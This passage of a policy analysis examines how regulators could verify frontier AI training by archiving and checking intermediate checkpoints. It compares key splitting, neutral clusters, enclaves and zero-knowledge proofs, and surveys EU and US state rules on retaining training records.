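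An escrow agent cannot tell what an encrypted deposit contains. The verifier should therefore have a few deposits opened soon after they arrive, while the developer can still replace a damaged file.

Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for leaving checkpoints with the developer, since nuclear material stays with the plant's operator. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the plant's accounts and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. In a checkpoint archive, the verifier's hashes would act as the seals. Unlike the theft of uranium, which leaves a shortage, copying a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged, so its hash will still match. Shavit warns that once a dangerous model exists, its weights can be copied undetectably. Checkpoints are easier to protect against loss, however, because a second copy can replace a lost file.

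### Dividing the key

Encryption lets a party store a file without being able to open it. The developer can store the encrypted checkpoints while several parties each hold part of the key. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, splits the key so that anyone with a chosen number of parts can recover it, while fewer parts reveal nothing about it.

To require two parts, the method makes the key the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. To require three parts, the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

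The developer, its regulator, a foreign verifier, an international body and a private agent might each hold one of five parts of the key, with any three needed to open the file. If each holder independently had a 5 per cent chance of losing its part, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.1 per cent. If all five parts were needed, that chance would be 23 per cent. With a three-part threshold, two holders could not open the file or block access to it, but three allied governments could do either.

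*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement called model locking, in which chips encrypt weights during training. Researchers can train and test a model but need an oversight body's key to use it elsewhere, which is meant to control deployment. An archive needs less control, because the developer can encrypt the stored copies in software and keep using its own model. This also avoids giving one body the power to withhold the model from its developer.

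In one reasonable arrangement, the developer and a separate provider would each store an encrypted copy of the sparse checkpoints, and the verifier would hold the hashes. Dividing the key among several parties would protect the provider's copy, but it would not prevent theft from the developer's systems, where the working model is unencrypted during use.

### Reasons to delete

Security alone may justify deleting checkpoints that are no longer likely to be needed for verification. Every extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model, and an old model may still be dangerous after it has lost its commercial value. If nobody has kept an unencrypted copy, destroying the only key to an encrypted checkpoint has the same effect as deleting the checkpoint, and takes much less time than overwriting petabytes of data.

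*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that training data stored for verification may include medical records or state secrets, and that keeping them may conflict with data-protection rules or customers' wishes. Its options include storing the data for only a few days, keeping them in the owner's jurisdiction, and letting data owners store their own records and supply them on request. The last option would require many owners to keep records for years, so it suits large organisations better than individuals.

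A Merkle tree lets a developer delete one person's document without invalidating the rest of the record. Su and colleagues hash each numbered record separately, so if the developer erases a document's text but keeps its hash, the other documents still match the original root.

The effect of deletions on re-execution depends on how exact the comparison is. A 20-billion-token segment contains about 20 million documents of 1,000 tokens, so a few deletions should make no noticeable difference within a 1 per cent tolerance. In a bitwise comparison, one missing document would almost certainly make the re-run fail. The developer could ask the verifier to check affected segments before deletion, or log each deletion request so that the verifier can allow for it afterwards.

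Deleting a person's record but keeping its hash may not fully protect them, because someone could guess a short record, such as a name and telephone number, hash the guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each document before hashing prevents this, provided the developer deletes the number along with the text. But it also stops a verifier from finding a forbidden paper by hashing its own copy. Developers have to decide whether to add these numbers before training, because changing the hashes later would break the commitment.

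Deleting documents does not remove what the model learned from them. Memorization fades as training continues, so an intermediate checkpoint may reveal more than the finished model does about the text it was recently trained on. This is another reason to encrypt intermediate checkpoints or delete them early.

During a copyright lawsuit, both sides may need the developer to preserve the data as evidence. But afterwards, the copyright owner may want every unauthorised copy destroyed, including the one in the training record. If a court orders destruction, the developer could first let the verifier search the disputed documents and re-run selected training segments that used them. It could then delete the text and keep the hashes and the results of the checks. Later verifiers would have to rely on those results, because nobody could repeat the checks exactly.

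## Commercial secrecy and what the verifier may see

Even with a secure archive, someone must decide who may open the files. A developer that offers its model only through a website or a paid API does not give customers the weights. An outsider with even one checkpoint would learn more about the model than those customers ever do, and one with a series of checkpoints would also learn how the developer made it.

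### What a series of checkpoints reveals

Any single checkpoint reveals the model's architecture, because the file lists the name and dimensions of every block of weights. A reader can use these to work out the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary.

The learning-rate schedule takes at least two checkpoints. Leaving out some refinements, Adam updates each weight as follows:

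new weight = old weight − learning rate × (average gradient ÷ √average squared gradient)

The optimizer state contains running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. If these are 0.002 and 0.0001, and the weight falls by 0.00002 in one step, then dividing the first average by the square root of the second gives 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.00002 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0001. This calculation doesn't work across 40 or more steps, because the averages change at every step. But weights generally move further when the learning rate is higher, so a verifier with 100 checkpoints could still tell roughly when the developer raised and lowered it.

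Anyone with the checkpoints can also learn about the training data. The memorization test lets a verifier confirm which segment of training used a document. A competitor with the same checkpoints could use the test to find out when the developer introduced public textbooks and code. If prediction error on mathematics fell sharply over a few days, the developer probably changed the data mixture then. The finished model retains only weak evidence of the order in which the data was used.

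Abandoned branches reveal what went wrong and what fixed it, especially if the developer records a reason for each restart, as suggested earlier. A day of training in the illustrative run costs about $1 million, so a competitor that uses this information to avoid a failed three-day experiment saves about $3 million.

The weights are the most sensitive part. Anyone who has them can run the model, and anyone who also has the optimizer state can continue training it, including from a point before the developer added safeguards.

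### Three kinds of secret

Architecture, training schedules, data mixtures and failed experiments are trade secrets. Disclosing them harms the developer, but the harm shrinks as competitors find or publish similar methods, so delaying disclosure by a year or two may be enough protection. Many of these secrets fit on a single page, so an inspector could remember them without copying a file.

Weights are a security matter because misuse would harm people outside the company. Delaying disclosure helps much less here, since an old model can remain dangerous. The same applies to documents the developer filtered out of the training data. A complete file of rejected papers on biological weapons is itself hazardous, and so is a verifier's list of papers to search for.

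Some training data, such as licensed books, medical records and customers' messages, belong to other people. The developer may have permission to train on them but not to show them to an inspector, and a confidentiality agreement between developer and verifier does not replace the owners' permission. The parties would need a legal exemption, the owners' consent, or a search program that reports its findings without displaying the text.

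It would be better to set the conditions of access separately for each part of the record, because classifying the whole record as "confidential" would restrict access to the learning rate as tightly as access to the weights.

### Levels of disclosure

| What the verifier receives | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | whether files have changed, whether segments join up, whether the data order follows the committed seed | whether training produced the files |
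| Summary statistics | whether the reported figures look like normal training | whether the figures are true |
| Selected segments | whether the declared data lead to the committed weights in those segments, within the tolerance | the other segments, and additions too small to notice |
| Full record under supervision | the same for any segment, and whether the declared data contain forbidden documents | small additions, and models trained outside the record |
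| Public release | the same, by anyone, with today's tests or later ones | the same, and whether the files date from the run, unless the developer committed to them then |

Developers could start by publishing hashes at almost no cost. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish hashes of their training records now, but notes that this would not prove they had trained no other models. To address that gap, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's outside connection that would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The design is still schematic, and it is meant to detect undeclared work, not to check whether declared work follows the rules.

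Summary statistics seem an attractive compromise because they reveal no documents or weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much a verifier can learn from them, using the partly fabricated runs described earlier. The trainers reported 13 figures at every step, plus one for each layer. For the training that never took place, they reported figures that resembled genuine ones.

None of the three detectors tested could tell these fabricated runs from honest ones. Given one run of each kind, a detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. However, one of the detectors rated runs with corrupted training examples as more suspicious than honest runs 98 per cent of the time for one type of network and every time for another.

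Reported statistics can expose faulty training that the developer reports truthfully, but not a false report. The experiments used very small networks and one kind of fabrication, but the result should also apply to larger models, because a detector that receives only reported figures has nothing to check them against.

The verifier can fix this by checking the reported statistics against committed weights. Nguyen and colleagues propose recalculating the statistics whenever the verifier re-executes a segment and comparing the results with what was reported. Shavit adds that a zero-knowledge proof could confirm the distance between two committed checkpoints without revealing either. A verifier could then look for unusual changes in the weights across the whole run without opening any checkpoint.

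Disclosing only selected segments protects the training data much better than it protects the weights. With 1,000 checkpoints, one segment of the illustrative run contains 0.1 per cent of the training data, but its two checkpoints each contain all 1 trillion weights. A verifier who took away a single late segment would have something close to the finished model. It is therefore still necessary to control where the verifier works, even when only a sample of segments is disclosed.

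### What outsiders have been given so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under a legal mandate. Developers can therefore negotiate what the institute sees. If it can only query the model, it cannot verify anything about the training data. The April 2026 survey also found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

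EleutherAI and the K2 team made their intermediate checkpoints public. Their releases show that a developer can disclose a great deal and still operate, but a company whose income depends on keeping its model closed would lose more by doing the same.

Between questioning a model and publishing its whole history, there are three main ways to check a secret record.

### A neutral cluster

Shavit describes the procedure for an isolated cluster that both sides trust:

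1. The developer gives the verifier hashes of its checkpoints, data, code and settings, and perhaps the distances between checkpoints.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run and which documents to sample.
3. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes, and the developer gives it the files.
4. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the segments and compares the results with the committed weights.
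5. The cluster reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
6. If the record passes, the cluster runs further programs to check the rules themselves, for example by searching the sampled data or testing the final model.

The short answer in step 5 protects the developer. Ten results of "passed" or "failed" contain at most ten bits of information, while a 14-terabyte checkpoint contains about 112 trillion. Even a badly designed checking program could leak very little through those results. The output of step 6 also needs to be short, because a program that printed long extracts from the data would undo this protection.

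Both sides still have to trust the cluster. The developer must be sure that it cannot communicate with the outside world and keeps no files afterwards, while the verifier needs to know that it calculates correctly. Shavit suggests that a trusted third party could run the cluster or, failing that, the two sides could oversee it jointly. He also thinks a separate cluster for each type of chip might be useful, to avoid differences in hardware.

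The proposal is an untested design with no measured cost, but its cost can be roughly estimated. A 1 per cent audit of the illustrative run would take about 393,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at the assumed price. Finishing it within 30 days would require about 550 GPUs, which would cost $12 million a year to keep available. Twelve such audits a year would use them at full capacity.

Shavit suggests that a smaller neutral cluster might be enough if the developer used its own data centre to recalculate extra checkpoints within a segment. The neutral cluster would then only check the results, in confidence.

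A regulator and a domestic company could probably set up such a cluster more easily than two rival governments could, because a court can punish the regulator or the company for tampering.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, which is called remote attestation. The developer can therefore keep its files in its own data centre while the verifier's program examines them in the enclave.

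AFTUNE, the audit system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, lets a customer check a cloud provider's fine-tuning of a model whose weights the customer may not see. The provider sends the customer hashes for each block (a few layers over a few training steps). Afterwards the customer picks a block and uses attestation to confirm that a secure enclave contains the right checking program. The enclave then recalculates the block and sends back only the result.

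Working in blocks avoids the main weakness of enclaves, which are slow and have little memory. Training a small image model entirely inside an enclave took 211 seconds instead of 6.8. In AFTUNE's tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, checking one block took 30 to 122 seconds, after up to 40 seconds spent reconstructing the starting state.

Frontier pretraining is harder to verify for two reasons. AFTUNE's customer already has the training data, whereas a regulator would be checking data that are secret too, so the enclave would also have to hold and search the documents. The values passed between layers would need far too much storage, as calculated earlier. The verifier would probably need enclaves that span many GPUs and hold the whole model.

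The parties also have to trust everything that runs inside the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for audits in which both sides have secrets, lists the firmware, the operating system's kernel and start-up program, the software that runs the application, and the application itself. A flaw in any of them could expose the data or falsify the result. Each layer therefore measures the next before handing over control, and the data owner releases the data only if every measurement matches the expected value.

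If the source code is open, anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the expected values. One honest person can then expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. But rebuilding confirms only that the enclave runs the published code, and any flaw in that code will appear in every rebuild.

Liu and Sharma rely partly on the opposite approach. In their system, a virtual machine with deliberately obscured code measures the rest of the software and generates the cryptographic keys. Outsiders receive a certificate that reveals little about the training, but both sides must rely on a component that is hard to inspect. The verifier also holds the complete starting state of the run. This reveals nothing in pretraining, where the starting weights are random numbers, but in fine-tuning it gives the verifier the whole base model.

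The hardware is the remaining weak point. AFTUNE's threat model excludes attacks on the enclave itself, and current chips, as noted earlier, are weak against attacks by governments. That weakness matters most when the developer under inspection is a government or is backed by one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted machine, because the verifier checks the developer's calculation mathematically. However, proving training is slow. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a proving time of 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10 million parameters. This is roughly a thousand times the figure Liu and Sharma cite for a model of that size, so the two figures may measure different things. At 882 seconds per step, proving 400,000 steps would take 11 years, for a model 100,000 times smaller than the one in the illustrative run.

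Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving something about the checkpoint instead of its training:

1. The verifier chooses a measure, such as prediction error, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The verifier chooses test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and returns the value with a proof.
5. The verifier checks the proof and whether the value is within the range.

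The developer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The proof shows that the committed weights, in the declared architecture, give the stated value on those texts. It does not establish which data the developer used, in what order, or whether the training record is true. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. The calculation uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the value may differ slightly from that of the deployed model.

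For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU. At 13 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, it takes 131 seconds, and the verifier can check it in under half a second. These times are totals for the main operations, each measured separately on artificial numbers, not the time of one complete proof for a trained model.

Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If this rate held at 1 trillion parameters, each checkpoint of the illustrative run would take 34 to 39 hours on one GPU, and 1,000 checkpoints would take about 0.1 per cent of the run's GPU-hours. An ordinary SHA-256 hash cannot directly replace this commitment, so a rule intended to allow proofs that rely on this commitment later should require it during training.

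A verifier could use these proofs for a confidential version of the memorization test. Suppose it wants to know whether a 13-billion-parameter model learned any of 300 pathogen papers, each 1,000 tokens long, between two checkpoints. Splitting each paper into two texts and testing both checkpoints takes 1,200 proofs, or about 44 hours on one GPU, and comparison papers would double that. Nobody has tried this, and the test's sensitivity to so few documents is unknown. The verifier would also have to send the developer the papers, which would reveal which ones it considers dangerous.

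Proofs of training itself are closer to practical for small fine-tunes. The system of Akgül and colleagues, described earlier, can also hide which documents went into each batch.

| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral cluster | none | none | the machines' isolation and accuracy |
| AFTUNE's enclaves | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 11–28% longer training, 30–122 seconds per block checked | the chip maker and all software in the enclave |
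| zkLLMPoT's proofs | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | 131 seconds per 512 tokens | the cryptography and the program that implements it |

Of the three options, only a neutral cluster could re-run a segment of frontier pretraining without a new kind of hardware or a large advance in cryptography. Its obstacles are mostly political and organisational. Enclaves are better suited to fine-tuning, and cryptographic proofs are better suited to answering specific questions about a single checkpoint.

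### Should access be limited to the finished model?

A developer can make the following case for keeping verifiers away from its checkpoints:

- The record contains methods that competitors want and weights that criminals or foreign governments could misuse.
- Every additional person or machine with access makes a leak more likely.
- Nobody can reverse a leak.
- A verifier can learn what it needs by testing the finished model.

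The claim that the contents are sensitive is plainly true of the weights and some data, but much weaker for hashes, the number of steps or the total compute.

How much inspectors add to the risk of a leak depends on who they are. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 18.1 per cent, and five equally reliable inspectors raise it to 18.5 per cent. If the five inspectors instead work for a rival state and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance rises to 52 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same objection can be weak against a domestic regulator and strong against a foreign one.

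Leaks are permanent, which is a good reason to prevent copying, but this does not rule out inspection in a place where nobody can copy anything.

The last claim does not hold for any promise about training data, because tests of the finished model do not show how the developer trained it. So the argument supports strict conditions on access to the training record, but not a complete refusal of access.

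Vetting the verifier's staff is the simplest such condition. Shavit points to the US Census Bureau, which gives researchers access to sensitive data in secure centres. Vetting lowers the risk of deliberate theft, but a vetted inspector will still remember an architecture or a learning rate, so developers could reasonably ask that inspectors not work for a competitor for a few years afterwards.

On-site inspection keeps the files in the building. Hostile governments have accepted inspections before. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance about American ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests cameras that reveal tampering, and checks of a data centre's design to rule out hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But counting machines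 does not show what they calculated, so inspectors would still need to re-run segments of the training. Some developers may also refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Shavit suggests that they could instead remove the storage devices from selected servers and send the chips to a neutral site.

Restricting verification to narrow questions limits what anyone can learn about a training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying their own activity. These chips could confirm that a run met agreed requirements without revealing its settings or exact test results. But the verifier has to know what to ask. A verifier limited to a list of forbidden documents would probably have missed the stray credential in the K2 team's test environments.

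A contract or statute could make the verifier pay for trade secrets it leaks, which would give it a reason to be careful. Such liability suits information whose value is mainly commercial, but it is a poor remedy for stolen weights, because the harm may fall on third parties and exceed anything the verifier could pay. Liability also requires proof of who leaked, which is difficult when employees and inspectors had the same files. If the dispute is between governments, there may be no court that both accept.

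Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can test many kinds of claim without access to checkpoints. An engineer who knows of an undeclared dataset can tell the verifier which week to examine, and the verifier can then re-run training segments from that week instead of randomly chosen ones. Confidentiality agreements would need an exception for such reports.

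## What current laws and company commitments require

As of early October 2026, no law or official code in the European Union appears to require a developer to save, commit to, disclose or keep intermediate checkpoints. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't appear to require this either, including the parts due to take effect by December 2026. The conclusion for the EU is based on the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models, the code of practice that accompanies them, and the regulation on how the European Commission may inspect a model. For California, it is based on the state's two statutes on training data and frontier models. For New York and Illinois, it is based on summaries of the laws, which list many duties but none about checkpoints. Other countries' laws would need a separate search.

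These laws require developers to keep documents, in some cases for ten years. But in a document, a developer can only claim that it filtered its data. Checking that claim by re-executing training requires saved weights, which the developer can delete while keeping every required document.

### Documents and weights in EU law

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, requires developers to keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it. Under an annex, the documentation must also cover the origin of the data, the filtering methods and the computing power used. Developers must give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such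 models.

The public gets a summary of the training content. The AI Office's template for this summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, so a reader might learn that the developer used a scientific publisher's site but not which papers the filter removed.

A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance some other way. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release and protecting these records from unintended alteration.

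The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with systemic risk, which the EU AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories agree to keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, the tests and the safety measures for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Because the chapter lists filtering of training data as an example of a safety measure, a signatory that relies on filtering has to describe it and keep the description, but does not have to keep evidence that the filtering took place.

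Two provisions in that chapter bear on whether signatories must keep a model's weights. Signatories must protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so deletion is allowed. They must also, with some exceptions, give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures while the model is on the market. That version may be a checkpoint from before safety training, so some signatories may in practice have to keep one. But they need not keep its optimizer state or any earlier checkpoint.

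Under the chapter, signatories also have to start collecting relevant information before they learn of a serious incident, because it may have been overwritten by then. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints, but the chapter does not extend it to them.

### What the Commission may demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes.

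*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026)*, which took effect on 10 August, allows access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also have the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the inspectors run.

No one has tested whether these powers cover intermediate checkpoints. The Commission could argue that it needs checkpoints as further information to judge whether the documentation is true. A developer could answer that the power to evaluate covers "the general-purpose AI model", and that a checkpoint from day 40 of training is not the model it placed on the market. The regulation also refers to infrastructure for hosting a model, which may not include the cluster that trained it. The Commission seems to have a stronger case for inspecting existing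 files than for ordering a re-run on the developer's machines. In either case, the power to inspect files does not require developers to keep them.

### State laws in the United States

California has two relevant statutes, both in force since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents to the state.

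SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its stricter requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. The law firm adds that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based.

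New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must get all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). In July 2026, SB 315 was the only AI law in the country that required such an audit.

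| Rule | Who is covered | What they document | Who may see it | How long they keep it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | developers of general-purpose models | training process, data, computing power | authorities; the public gets a summary | no period stated | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | developers that sign | the same, plus tests and safety measures | AI Office; summaries may be public | 10 years; incidents 5 years | August 2025 |
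| California AB 2013 | developers of generative AI offered in the state | summary of training datasets | public | no period stated | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | developers above 10²⁶ operations | safety framework, transparency reports, incidents | public; state officials for incidents | 5 years for passages withheld from publication | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | largely as in California | largely as in California | public and state officials | largely as in California | January 2027 |
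| Illinois SB 315 | largely as in California | the same, plus an annual audit | public, state officials and the auditor | 5 years for withheld passages | audits from January 2028 |

The five-year period in the Illinois row comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act also sets retention rules for audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

### An inspection of the illustrative run

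The illustrative run might fall under the EU's stricter rules and escape the state frontier laws. A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

With 20 trillion tokens, the run passes the EU's threshold if the model uses about 83 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. To pass the states' threshold, it would have to use about 833 billion, far more than a sparse model uses. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but this would rarely make up the difference.

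Suppose the developer has signed the EU code, and the AI Office starts an inspection 18 months after the model's release.

| Item | Can the Commission ask for it? | Must the developer still have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of training, data and filtering | yes | yes |
| Released weights | yes | no fixed period |
| Source code | yes | no fixed period |
| Training data and its exact order | probably, as further information | no |
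| Intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state | arguable | no |
| Hashes from the time of training | probably, if the developer made any | no |

The inspector can lawfully obtain a full description of how the developer filtered its data but may have no way to test it. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes and kept only the latest three, it deleted the one from day 40 within two and a half hours, nearly two months before training ended. Deleting it would not normally break any rule. American courts do expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, but that duty seldom arises in the middle of a training run.

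Under EU law, the Commission has five years to fine a developer, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. It could therefore still be pursuing a developer over a false statement long after the evidence is gone. Keeping 100 full checkpoints of the illustrative run in archival storage for ten years would cost about $168,000 at the prices given earlier, or under 0.2 per cent of the training cost.

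### Company commitments

Recent promises by AI companies concern access and oversight more than records. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators present during training could receive each hash as the developer makes it and notice if one is missing. But nothing known about the pledge obliges either company to keep checkpoints for them.

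Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, but an auditor appointed under it could still ask whether a company can prove what it trained on.

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about keeping weights. In November 2025, it said it would preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the models' possible interests. For the illustrative run, such a promise would preserve one 2-terabyte file of 16-bit weights, which is enough to confirm the last entry in a chain of hashes but not to re-run any training.

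No large developer of closed models is known to have promised to keep training logs or intermediate checkpoints for a verifier. EleutherAI and the K2 team went further in their public releases, but those releases do not commit anyone to doing the same next time.

### Ways to add a requirement

The most direct route is a new statute, which could require all four steps: saving, committing, disclosing and keeping. The duty should begin when training begins. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* already defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model or "initiates the training" of one, so its definition would suit such a duty.

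The EU could impose some of these requirements without a new law. Article 53 allows the Commission to amend the list of technical documentation as technology develops, and checkpoint hashes could easily be added to it. A 14-terabyte checkpoint may not count as documentation, so a duty to keep the checkpoints themselves would probably require new legislation. The article also lets the Commission set methods for measuring computing power, which would help with the compute accounting described earlier.

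Technical standards could specify details that a statute should leave out, such as the file format, the hash function and the way to measure tolerance. Under Article 53, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. However, standards take years to write, and nobody can sensibly set a tolerance for frontier models until someone has measured the noise.

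A developer could also bind itself by promising in its published safety framework to commit to and keep checkpoints. SB 53 allows California to penalise a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, and in Illinois the auditor would have to check the promise from 2028. This may be the quickest route, though a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

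Governments that buy AI models, publishers that license data and companies that pay for fine-tuning could all require a training record in their contracts. Contracts can be very specific and need no legislation. But they help only with models trained after the contract is signed, and a developer that finds the terms too intrusive can turn down the business. Few private buyers could re-run a segment of frontier training themselves, so they would need a shared verifier.

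According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. A licence could require auditors to know how to handle checkpoints, a skill financial auditors do not have.

### A fixed interval or a detection target

A rule such as "keep a checkpoint every 2.4 hours" would be easy to follow and enforce, but it would become outdated. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act allows the threshold to be updated but doesn't adjust it automatically, while the computing power behind frontier models doubles about every six months.

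If clusters sped up at that rate for two years and developers used the whole gain to process more tokens, a 2.4-hour segment would grow from 20 billion tokens to 320 billion. With a 1 per cent tolerance, the smallest addition a verifier could expect to notice would rise from 200 million tokens to 3.2 billion, even if every developer followed the rule.

A rule can instead state what the verifier must be able to detect and let the interval follow. The target needs at least four numbers:

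- the amount of undeclared data and the length of training it is spread over
- the chance of detecting it
- the share of training the verifier will re-run
- the acceptable rate of false alarms

Suppose the target is a 95 per cent chance of catching undeclared data spread evenly over any tenth of the illustrative run, when the verifier re-runs 1 per cent. As calculated earlier, this takes 29 random draws. The number of segments is then

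29 draws ÷ 1% = 2,900 segments

This means saving a checkpoint about every 50 minutes, which is close to how often Ling-1T's developers already saved them. Archiving them all for a year would cost about $490,000. With a 1 per cent tolerance, the verifier could expect to detect the addition if it was at least 20 billion tokens over the ten days. If better software cut the tolerance to 0.1 per cent, the verifier could detect 2 billion from the same checkpoints.

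The rule should state the amount in tokens rather than as a share of the run, because a collection of dangerous papers does not become safer when the developer adds more harmless text around it. For a future run of 80 trillion tokens, a target of "any tenth of the run" would still require 2,900 checkpoints, but the smallest addition a verifier could expect to catch would grow to 80 billion tokens. To keep the same protection, the target would have to stay at 20 billion tokens spread over any 2 trillion, which would require about 11,900 checkpoints and more storage.

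Compliance with a detection target is harder to check than compliance with a fixed saving interval. A developer can tell whether it saved a file every 2.4 hours, but whether its record meets a detection target depends on noise measurements that it and the verifier may dispute. Small developers would also have to hire people to calculate whether they meet the target.

As a compromise on security, the EU code lists specific protections but lets signatories replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective. A checkpoint rule could work the same way, with a default interval that the regulator recalculates from the target every year. A developer could follow the default without further justification, or choose a different schedule if it showed through test re-runs that the schedule met the target.
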